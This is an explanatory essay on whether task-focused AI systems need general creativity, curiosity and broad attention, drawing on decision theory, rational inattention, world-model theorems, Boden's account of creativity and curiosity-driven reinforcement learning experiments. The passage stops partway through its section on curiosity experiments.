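# Do task-focused AI systems need general creativity and broad attention?

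## What narrow, curious and attentive mean for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program only plays chess, while a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can write software, translate a letter and answer questions about Roman history. Researchers disagree about whether a system can become extremely good at one kind of work without this wider range or anything resembling curiosity about the rest of the world. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that specialised systems could be more efficient than general ones and might pose fewer safety risks, since they may have fewer dangerous capabilities. The disagreement also bears on whether general intelligence could arise by accident from work on a particular task, or only if somebody set out to build it.

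An AI system might be built only to design proteins. A user specifies a shape or function, and the system proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a protein with that shape or function. Would the system need to be inventive in general, as good at jokes or proofs as at enzymes? Would it need to be interested in anything besides proteins?

An AI system's skill at protein design does not show how broad its abilities are, even though people who design proteins can do many other things too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why machines differ from people in this respect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would have served for other skills too. A chess program's designers can instead supply the skill through built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data, so the general intelligence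 behind its play may be theirs.

### Four kinds of breadth

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe narrow AI as systems that perform a fixed set of tasks in a narrow domain, perhaps very well. Their main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph, also classes protein-folding systems as narrow. Both uses concern what a system can do. But arguments about specialisation use "narrow" for four properties without distinguishing them, even though they can vary separately. A system's objective is narrow when it is scored on only one thing, whether in training or by the user. Its training data are narrow when they come from one field. Its abilities are narrow when it performs well in one domain or a few related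 ones and fails elsewhere. Its attention is narrow when only a small part of the information it can access affects what it does.

A board-game program is narrow in all four respects. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, had winning as its only objective, trained only on game positions, could only choose moves, and took in only the board. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

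A language model's objective, predicting the next word of a text, is just as narrow, but its data cover much of what people have written. Predicting the next word of a chemistry paper, a contract and a recipe takes some knowledge of chemistry, law and cooking, so the model has broad abilities even though its objective is narrow.

A coding agent differs again. It is a language model with tools for opening files, editing them and running tests, and somebody gives it a single task, such as finding the fault that makes a payment page crash. In a good run its attention is also narrow, focused on the error message and a handful of files, but its abilities remain broad. Michaud and colleagues note that coding assistants have a great deal of knowledge that this use never requires.

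A system is task-focused if developers train it, or users direct it, to do well at one task, whatever else it can do. It is narrow if it is competent in only one domain or a few related ones, and general if it is competent across many unrelated domains, including at tasks nobody specifically trained it for. A coding agent is therefore task-focused but not narrow. The protein designer is assumed to be task-focused, which leaves open whether it would need broad data, broad abilities or broad attention to do its job superbly. The answer could differ for each.

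None of these distinctions is sharp. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat generality as a matter of degree along very many dimensions, because there are many possible goals and environments, and any scheme for weighting them into one score is arbitrary. Even humans do badly in the deep sea and cannot detect electric fields in water. Still, a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, and the question requires only comparisons of that kind.

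### How training shapes a system

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them, and they start out at random values. During training the network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output lies from the desired one. Calculus then yields, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves each parameter slightly that way. In symbols,

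$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient (the list of slopes) and $\eta$ for the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and training repeats the step a great many times. Nobody writes the resulting skills in by hand. The loss is what drives the changes, so the procedure exerts no direct pressure to register a distinction that makes no difference to the loss.

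Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a huge and varied body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. It is about 0.1 if $p$ was 0.9, and about 4.6 if $p$ was 0.01. Pretraining produces a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller and usually narrower set of data, such as medical questions with good answers. Michaud and colleagues report that developers today typically make specialised models this way, starting from a general model, and seldom train them from scratch on data from one field, though there are notable exceptions. Users can also adapt a foundation model without changing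 its parameters, by writing instructions into its input or supplying documents for it to draw on.

Reinforcement learning trains a system using only a score, without model answers. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, describe an agent on a rectangular grid that moves one cell at a time in any of four directions and receives a reward if it reaches a goal cell within a fixed number of steps. Some cells are pits that the agent cannot leave. An untrained agent moves at random. When a series of moves ends at the goal, the learning rule makes those moves more likely in similar positions, and over many attempts the agent learns a route. Developers apply the same principle to coding agents by rewarding them when the programs they write pass their tests.

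An agent that learns by reward must choose between exploration and exploitation. Suppose it has found a roundabout route to the goal. It can exploit what it has learned by taking that route again, or explore by trying a turn whose result is uncertain. The turn may reveal a shorter route, which matters when the agent starts far from the goal and has few steps to reach it. It may also waste the attempt or lead into a pit. One simple rule is to take a random action a small fraction of the time and the best known action otherwise. Such exploration is the simplest sense in which a machine could be "curious", though the word also covers an extra reward for novelty and an open-ended interest that serves no task.

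The grid also shows how the range of training can limit the range of ability. If the goal usually lay in the upper half during training, the agent may learn to reach goals only there. Burden and Hernández-Orallo use such cases to separate capability from generality. They define the difficulty of a layout as one minus the probability that a random walker succeeds in it, and then plot the agent's success rate against difficulty. Capability is the area under that curve, and generality is roughly how steeply the curve falls. If two agents have the same area, the more general one succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and then drops off sharply, while the less general one fails in some easy cases. An agent that finds only nearby goals therefore counts as general but not very capable, while one that finds only goals in the upper half counts as not general. Burden and Hernández-Orallo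 acknowledge that the measure ignores whether the tasks come from very different fields, so it could not by itself distinguish a system that only designs proteins from one that is skilled in many fields.

### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden gave the study of machine creativity its standard vocabulary. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines an idea or object as creative if it is new, surprising and of some value. New can mean new to whoever has the idea, or new in all of history. She treats creativity as an aspect of ordinary intelligence that rests on memory, perception, conceptual thinking and self-criticism, and therefore as a matter of degree.

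Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", and finds things that its mostly unspoken rules allowed but nobody had noticed. Boden compares this to turning off a motorway onto a lane that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which she compares to re-routing the motorway. For example, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that constraint and proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

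Boden concedes that the boundary between exploration and transformation is soft, because even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change is deep. She also holds that the great majority of what creative scientists and artists do is exploration. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) adapts her scheme to language models as three search operations. Combination changes the source from which a solution takes its structure, exploration changes the candidate solution under fixed rules, and transformation changes the rules about what counts as a solution.

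For a specialised system, Boden's three kinds of creativity differ in how much knowledge they require from outside the field. Exploring the space of possible proteins takes knowledge of proteins, but combining ideas can take much broader knowledge. Boden considered combination the hardest of the three for machines, because a computer can pair stored concepts endlessly but has trouble making pairs that have a point. Shakespeare's image of sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care" works only for a reader who knows about worry, mending and torn clothes. Even JAPE, a program that makes simple punning riddles, needed a network of more than 30,000 linked units of vocabulary. Combination requires less outside knowledge in a tightly constrained field, and her examples there include Deep Blue's novel combinations of moves and chemistry programs that suggest molecules with possible medical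 uses. Boden wrote this before large language models, whose pretraining covers much of the general knowledge that she found missing.

Transformation is difficult for a different reason. Programs that make random changes to their own rules already existed when Boden wrote, and she judged such changes relatively easy to produce. She says the hard part in art is stating what makes a result good, so in the image-making programs she describes, a person chose the best images in every generation. Evaluation may be easier in protein design, because a laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to its target.

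*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that Boden built her scheme around a human creator, and that it leaves unsettled whether a machine has intentions or can surprise itself. These are fair doubts about whether a machine is "really" creative, which Boden herself regards as a philosophical question without a clear answer. They matter less for whether a specialised system can produce new and valuable work.

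### Two senses of attention

In psychology, selective attention means using some of the available information and ignoring the rest. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, calls attention in general "the flexible control of limited computational resources". In one kind of experiment she reviews, people fix their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue indicates where a faint striped pattern will probably appear. They judge the pattern's orientation less well when it appears somewhere else. Attention also affects learning. Turk-Browne and colleagues showed people a stream of red and green shapes and had them watch for repeats in one colour. Unknown to the participants, certain triplets of shapes tended to occur together. Afterwards, they recognised the triplets in the colour they had watched but not those in the other. Lindsay also describes an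 exception, an experiment in which people learned something from background motion too faint to notice.

Engineers use the same word for a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, defines attention as a weighted sum. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token to get a score for each pair, scales the scores, and turns them into weights with a function called softmax:

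$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The weights are positive and add up to one. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the two weaker ones still contribute. GPT-type models derive the queries, keys and values from the same text, an arrangement known as self-attention (*Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, 2026).

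Researchers disagree about how closely attention in AI systems resembles human attention. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) counts the transformer's weighting as a form of selective attention because it gives some inputs more influence than others. Lindsay finds less resemblance. Self-attention lets the network interpret each word using the words around it, but has no obvious top-down signal that picks out what the current task needs. She regards it more as a way of encoding the input well than as a way of selecting when capacity is limited. In *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) reject the comparison for transformers that process images. Lindsay also describes a system closer to human attention, a network trained by reinforcement learning that receives only a small patch of an image at a time and must choose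 where to look next.

This dispute is partly about the definition, and that part can be left unresolved for the protein designer. Both specialised and general systems can use attention layers, and having them does not show how much of the available information influences the result. A more direct test is to change one piece of that information and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

### The main positions

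One view is that task-focused systems need generality, because the hardest work in any field draws on knowledge and inventiveness from many others. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) disagree, and in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* they call on the field to specialise. A third view is that it depends on the task. Michaud and colleagues lend some support to this view, observing in 2025 that the most competent systems in any given domain were general ones, but that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad corpus of text.

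## Theory: how much an agent should explore and attend to

Whether a specialised system needs curiosity or wide attention is partly a mathematical question. Given the task, the options and the resources needed to gather information, one can calculate how much exploring and observing is worthwhile. Decision theory, economics and reinforcement learning theory all contain such results. Most of them support the view that the answer depends on the task, and they show which features of the task matter.

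### The value of information

Suppose an automated laboratory makes an enzyme in batches. Its usual recipe yields 0.8 grams per batch. An untried recipe yields either 0.9 or 0.1 grams, with equal chance, and a single batch shows which. If $N$ batches remain before the project ends, the usual recipe will yield $0.8N$ grams in all. Trying the new recipe first yields 0.5 grams on average from the trial batch. After that the laboratory uses whichever recipe is better, so each later batch yields 0.9 or 0.8 grams with equal chance, or 0.85 on average. The trial pays if

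$$0.5 + 0.85(N-1) > 0.8N,$$

which holds when $N$ is greater than 7. The trial costs 0.3 grams on average and gains 0.05 grams on every later batch, so it takes six later batches to break even. With ten batches left, trying the new recipe is expected to give 8.15 grams against 8.0. With three left it gives 2.2 against 2.4.

The value of information is how much an agent expects learning something to improve its performance on its task. It can be zero even when the agent is very uncertain. If the new recipe yielded either 0.7 or 0.1 grams, neither result would make the laboratory switch, so the trial would not be worth running, however many batches remained. A curiosity bonus, which is an extra reward for reaching something new, would still reward the agent for running it.

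Even an option that will probably fail can be worth trying if the task will be repeated enough times. If the chance of the 0.9-gram yield were only one in a hundred, the trial would lose 0.692 grams on average and gain an average of 0.001 grams in each later batch, so it would break even after 692 later batches. A task-focused system in heavy use can therefore have good reason to explore widely within its task, even if it has no interest in novelty for its own sake.

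Operators can also run many copies of an AI system, and the copies can share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies each run a laboratory with one batch left. None would gain from trying the new recipe alone, since it yields an expected 0.5 grams and the known recipe yields 0.8. But if one copy tries it and shares the result, the expected total is 849.65 grams, compared with 800 if nobody tries. If each laboratory had a hundred batches left, each copy would gain from running its own trial, but 999 of the thousand trials would be redundant and would waste about 350 grams in total. The group should therefore explore more than a lone system would, even though almost none of the copies explore. This works only if the recipe behaves the same way in every laboratory and the others can wait for the result.

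The calculation also needs a list of options and a probability for each outcome. It can't be applied to a recipe that nobody has thought of, and an argument for general creativity would have to start from that limitation.

### Rational inattention

The laboratory could learn only by acting, just as an oil prospector can find out what lies underground only by drilling a test well. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) takes the oil example from the economist Christopher Sims. Often, though, the information is already available and the difficulty is in processing it. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) modelled this by assuming that an agent's actions can depend on its observations only through a channel of limited capacity. In a common later version, the agent can observe anything as precisely as it likes, but its payoff falls by $\lambda$ for each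 unit of information it processes.

A bakery must set the price of a loaf. The best price depends on the costs of flour, wages and electricity, which vary independently and follow normal distributions. Each cost $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the best price changes by $a_i$ when that cost rises by one unit. The bakery's loss is the squared difference between the price it sets and the best price. Ignoring cost $i$ adds $a_i^2\sigma_i^2$ to the expected loss, so this amount is the value of knowing that cost.

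Observing a cost reduces the uncertainty about it from $\sigma_i^2$ to some smaller variance $v_i$. Information theory measures the information this takes as $\frac{1}{2}\ln(\sigma_i^2/v_i)$, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The bakery therefore chooses $v_i$ to minimise

$$a_i^2 v_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_i^2}{v_i}, \qquad v_i \le \sigma_i^2.$$

The first term is the loss from the uncertainty that remains, and the second is the price of the information. The slope of this expression with respect to $v_i$ is $a_i^2 - \lambda/(2v_i)$, which is zero at $v_i = \lambda/(2a_i^2)$. If that value lies below $\sigma_i^2$, the bakery observes the cost until only that much variance is left. Otherwise the best choice is $v_i = \sigma_i^2$, which means not looking at all. The bakery thus observes a cost only if

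$$a_i^2\sigma_i^2 > \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

and the share of the variance that it removes is $1 - \lambda/(2a_i^2\sigma_i^2)$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, and stakes of 4, 1 and 0.1 give these results:

| Cost | Stake | Variance removed | Information bought | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 4 | 87.5% | 1.04 nats | 0.5 |
| Wages | 1 | 50% | 0.35 nats | 0.5 |
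| Electricity | 0.1 | none | none | 0.1 |

Electricity does affect the best price, but the bakery ignores it completely because processing even a little information about it would take more effort than it is worth. If $\lambda$ fell to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.05 and the bakery would remove half of the variance in electricity costs too. Easier processing is therefore a reason to attend to more, and an AI system that can read a thousand files for a few pence should ignore less than a person would.

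The separate thresholds apply only if the bakery has to look at each cost separately. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that an agent free to observe any combination of the costs would observe only the weighted sum that determines the best price. An accountant's figure for the total cost of a loaf would be such a sum. The stake in this figure is 5.1, so the bakery would remove about 90% of its variance, and electricity would influence the price after all. The form in which an agent receives information therefore partly determines what it can ignore.

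The formula for how much attention information requires is also open to doubt. It treats telling 49 balls from 51 as no harder than telling 10 from 90, whereas people in experiments find the former much harder. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the broad predictions, such as more attention to more important things, to hold under a different formula, though the exact threshold would change.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent must already know the stakes. Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory fits repeated decisions best, where an agent has had the chance to learn what matters. Their example is a driver, who knows where to look for traffic signs but is unlikely to pick out the most useful information when the car ahead bursts a tyre and spins. Wrong beliefs misdirect attention as well as action. If the bakery wrongly believes that electricity costs hardly change, it will not look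 at them and may never discover the mistake. Even a strictly task-focused system therefore has a reason to occasionally check some of the things it normally ignores.

### What a world model can leave out

A system that plans ahead needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will respond to the system's actions. The same question arises about how much this model should contain. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to decide whether a drawer will open. Its model can omit the texture of the wood but must track whether the drawer may be latched. Researchers call this kind of simplification state abstraction.

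*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) formally defines a set of variables as sufficient for a task if, given the agent's action, the reward depends on the state of the world only through those variables and the ones that feed into them a step earlier. The set is minimal if removing any variable would make it insufficient. The minimal set for opening the drawer includes the latch but not the texture.

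Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, go further and allow a model to be wrong about things that do matter somewhat, provided the errors leave its evaluations unchanged. Agents that learn by reward commonly use a value function $v$, which assigns to each state the total reward the agent expects from there on. They improve it with the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, the update is

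$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $p$ gives the probabilities of the possible next states $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. In words, a state is worth the reward that comes at once plus the discounted value of wherever the agent is likely to end up. A model replaces $r$ and $p$ with its own estimates. It is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it produces the same update for every one of them.

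Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.3 and to state B with probability 0.7. If both states are worth 10, the expected value is 10 whatever the probabilities, so a model that wrongly predicts A every time is still harmless for planning. If A is worth 10 and B is worth nothing, the true expected value is 3, but the faulty model gives 10. Only a model with the right probability gives the correct value in this case. Each additional value function can rule out more models, and a rich enough collection leaves only the true one.

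Grimm and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to a model that is directly useful for planning. They argue that this principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that learns its own model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, points out that the classical way of learning a model ignores how the agent will use the model, and may put effort into irrelevant features.

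Leaving out detail makes a model less flexible. *Physical AI* notes that a state description good enough to rank one policy's actions may be useless for estimating forces or pursuing another objective. For example, a model that omits texture can't help the robot's owner find out whether the drawer needs sanding. How much a model must contain therefore depends on how many different questions it must help answer. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) uses this point to connect this work with a theorem about agents that pursue many goals.

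### The world-model theorem

The idea that controlling a system well requires a model of it is old. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces it to Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem (1970), which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) think the theorem's proof does not fully support this claim, and they offer a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. On their reading, the 1970 proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator follows a fixed rule, which might be to take the same action in every state.

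The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and then immediately switching on the dishwasher. A goal may also allow alternative sequences, and completing any one of them achieves it. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal of at most that depth its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have.

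Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ from its choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment. Rare events are an exception. For $P = 0.01$, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent might act as though the event never happens.

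The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability $p$ that pressing a button turns on a lamp. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: press the button ten times and have the lamp come on at most $k$ times, or press it ten times and have the lamp come on more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two. If $p$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is about 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is about 0.62. A good agent will therefore bet on "more than $k$" when $k$ is six and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is seven, and the observer can infer from this switch that $p$ is near 0.7. More presses make the estimate more precise. An imperfect agent may bet wrongly when the two alternatives are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less accurate.

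The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal must be achieved on the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it. It will choose the same action whether two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. The agent may need only a lookup table of good immediate responses.

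Real agents seldom meet the theorem's standard of competence at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that did not. They trained agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment. Agents that randomise still need a world model, but the model recovered from them is less accurate.

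In the theorem, a general agent is one that can pursue many goals in one environment. A warehouse robot able to carry out any sequence of errands in its building would qualify, and the theorem would require it to have an accurate model of that building and nothing else. The robot could still lack competence in unrelated domains, so the theorem does not show that task-focused systems need broad competence. The proof also leaves open whether the agent uses the model to plan, because it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information.

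Within one environment, however, a few goals can be enough for an agent to learn a surprisingly complete model. The proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes an agent trained to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four target positions. The experimenters extracted an accurate model of the arm from this agent, and a new policy trained on that model performed almost optimally on three goals the agent had never pursued. This supports Richens and colleagues' suggestion that training on simple tasks could produce abilities nobody trained for, though here those abilities concern only the arm.

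Other work finds that even a capable agent may know only parts of its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only at bottlenecks, the few transitions that determine success. If an agent is not competent across the set of goals, its behaviour would look just as good under some false model of the environment, so its choices do not show which model is right. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) similarly proves that an agent that performs well must remember the differences between past events that matter for its decisions by more than a certain margin, and that an agent with the smallest sufficient memory retains no others.

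Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of the theorem for partial models. If an agent plans well on most tasks drawn from some distribution, using only the actions likely to have their intended effect, it must have an accurate model of what those actions do. Picking up a block is such an action when the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room. The theorem does not require the agent to model other actions.

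They also calculate what an agent gains by ignoring the other actions. Suppose a task takes five moves in the right order, and ten moves are possible at each point. Random search over all ten takes 100,000 attempts on average. If three of the moves are enough, a search restricted to those three takes 243, but if the solution includes any of the seven excluded moves, this search will never find it. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded moves a small probability. If their combined probability is one fifth at each point, a solution that needs none of them takes about 740 attempts on average, about three times as many as the restricted search, and a solution that needs one takes about 6,900. They add a method that adapts this probability to the task, which requires further search in proportion to the length of the solution.

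In their experiments, a language model predicted the results of moves by a simulated robot pushing blocks together on a table. With three blocks, the search over all moves never found a rewarding arrangement within its limit of four simulations, while the restricted search needed 2.75 simulations on average. With seven blocks, the restricted search averaged a reward of 0.21, compared with −0.84 for the full search. These are averages over only four runs of one kind of task, and the researchers had to describe the robot's basic skills to the language model by hand.

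An agent needs still more knowledge if its environment can change. Suppose two gauges on a machine always move together because one drives the other. A robot that receives new goals in an unchanged factory does not need to know which gauge drives which, but it does if somebody may jam or replace one of them. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. A system with a single task in a changing world may therefore need to understand more than a system with many tasks in a stable one.

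### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, seems to count against general systems altogether. It holds that no learning algorithm is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. For example, an algorithm might have to learn which of three objects belong to a category after seeing the right answers for two of them. Of the eight possible sets of answers, exactly two fit what it has seen, one in which the remaining object belongs and one in which it does not. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. An algorithm can therefore do better than chance on some problems only by doing worse on others.

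Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue for specialisation, saying that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem well. But Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that the average over all possible problems has little to do with the problems anyone wants to solve. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. Most strings have no such pattern. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The theorem's average therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no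 pattern to learn.

Goldblum and colleagues argue, however, that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. A single learner that favours simple explanations can then do well in many fields. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not show that one system cannot be good at many real tasks. Whether such a system would match a specialised one at a particular task depends on two things the theorem does not determine: how much learning one real task helps or hinders learning another, and how much computing power is available.

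### Which tasks are separable

All these calculations start from a given description of the task. The laboratory has its list of recipes, the bakery knows its stakes, and Richens and colleagues begin with a complete set of states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* derives a modular organisation of memory for agents whose tests fall into separate blocks, but it assumes the division into blocks. A designer cannot use any of these results to check whether the description has left out something important.

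A task is separable from the rest of the world if a limited set of variables determines the reward and, together with the agent's actions, determines how those variables change. The rules of chess make it separable. The weather, for example, does not affect which moves are legal, so a chess program does not need information about it. Most work outside games has no rules that guarantee separability. A payment page may crash because of an error in three lines of code, or because a bank changed its security requirements last week.

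Whether protein design requires broad attention depends on the goal. If the goal is a molecule that binds to a target in a test tube, its sequence and the chemistry of the solution may be all that matters. A medicine must also avoid provoking the immune system, survive storage and be possible to manufacture in quantity. Some of those requirements are further chemistry, which a specialised system could learn, while others involve hospitals, factories and patients who miss doses. Theory can show how much a system may ignore once the relevant variables are known, but identifying those variables requires experiments on the task itself.

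## Experiments that add curiosity to a learning system

An agent that does not yet know which parts of the world matter to its task has to find out. People often do this out of curiosity, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a capable machine need not be curious to do it. He thinks people run together curiosity as something they value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave them, and curiosity as a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until one can explain it. He argues that an AI system that achieves difficult things will probably need the behaviours, but could arrive at them by working out that knowledge would help. He compares this to how a robot sent to fetch coffee would avoid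 trucks. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is wrecked, so it has reason to reject plans that put it in front of a truck, even if it does not fear death.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, goes further in a reply on the same page. In his view, training by reward makes an agent curious only when curiosity helps it earn more reward. The environment must hold something worth learning (in decision theory, information must have value), and the agent must be able to remember it, use it and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of learning it. Plants meet few of these conditions and are never curious. Even where the conditions hold, Branwen thinks machines have substitutes for curiosity that animals lack. A kitten must play to learn to hunt because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start with the parameters of a fully trained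 one. Machines can also pool experience across a fleet, practise in simulation, or learn from the enormous record of what people have already tried.

Another commenter grants that a superintelligent system could plan to explore whenever exploring was useful, but objects, "how do you get there?" On this view, a built-in drive gives the system extra reward while it still knows too little to plan, so it can improve through free play.

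These claims are partly testable. If the objection is right, some learners that receive only the task's reward should get stuck on tasks they could learn with a built-in drive. If Branwen is right, other sources of experience should also let them learn those tasks. Researchers tried both approaches, mostly on video games and mostly between 2015 and 2020.

### How a curiosity bonus works

A curiosity bonus builds the drive in directly. At each step the agent predicts something about what it will observe, and the training program adds the error of that prediction to whatever the task pays:

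$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \times \text{prediction error}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much surprise counts relative to the task. For example, suppose an agent in a game can stay in a familiar room, where it collects a coin worth 0.5 on every visit, or enter a room it has never seen. Its prediction error is 0.1 in the familiar room and 2 in the new one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the total reward is 0.55 in the familiar room and 1 in the new room, so training pushes the agent toward the new room. As the agent gets used to that room, its predictions improve. Once the error there falls to 0.2, the reward is only 0.1, and the familiar room is again the better choice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward in the new room would have been at most 0.2, and the agent would have stayed in the familiar room.

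In the most common early design, the agent predicts what its own action will lead to, such as the next screen of the game or a compressed description of it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a stranger one. They create a neural network with random parameters, called the target, and never train it. It turns any screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent has seen and learns to output the same numbers as the target. The bonus for a screen $x$ is the squared difference between the two outputs:

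$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

If the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) for a new screen and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2), the bonus is 0.04 + 1, or 1.04. After the predictor has seen many similar screens, it may output (0.3, −1.1), and the bonus drops to 0.01. The error is therefore a rough measure of how unfamiliar a screen is. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of examples of another digit, and found that more examples led to a lower error on that digit.

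### Agents trained on curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed the task's reward and trained agents on prediction error alone. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, and recorded the score but never used it in training. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by learning to stay alive.

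Curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games with one way of describing the screen and in 70% with the other. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent scored points as a by-product of its curiosity. It also avoided losing, because a new game begins with the full wall, which it had seen many times. In Super Mario Bros., an agent playing 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels.

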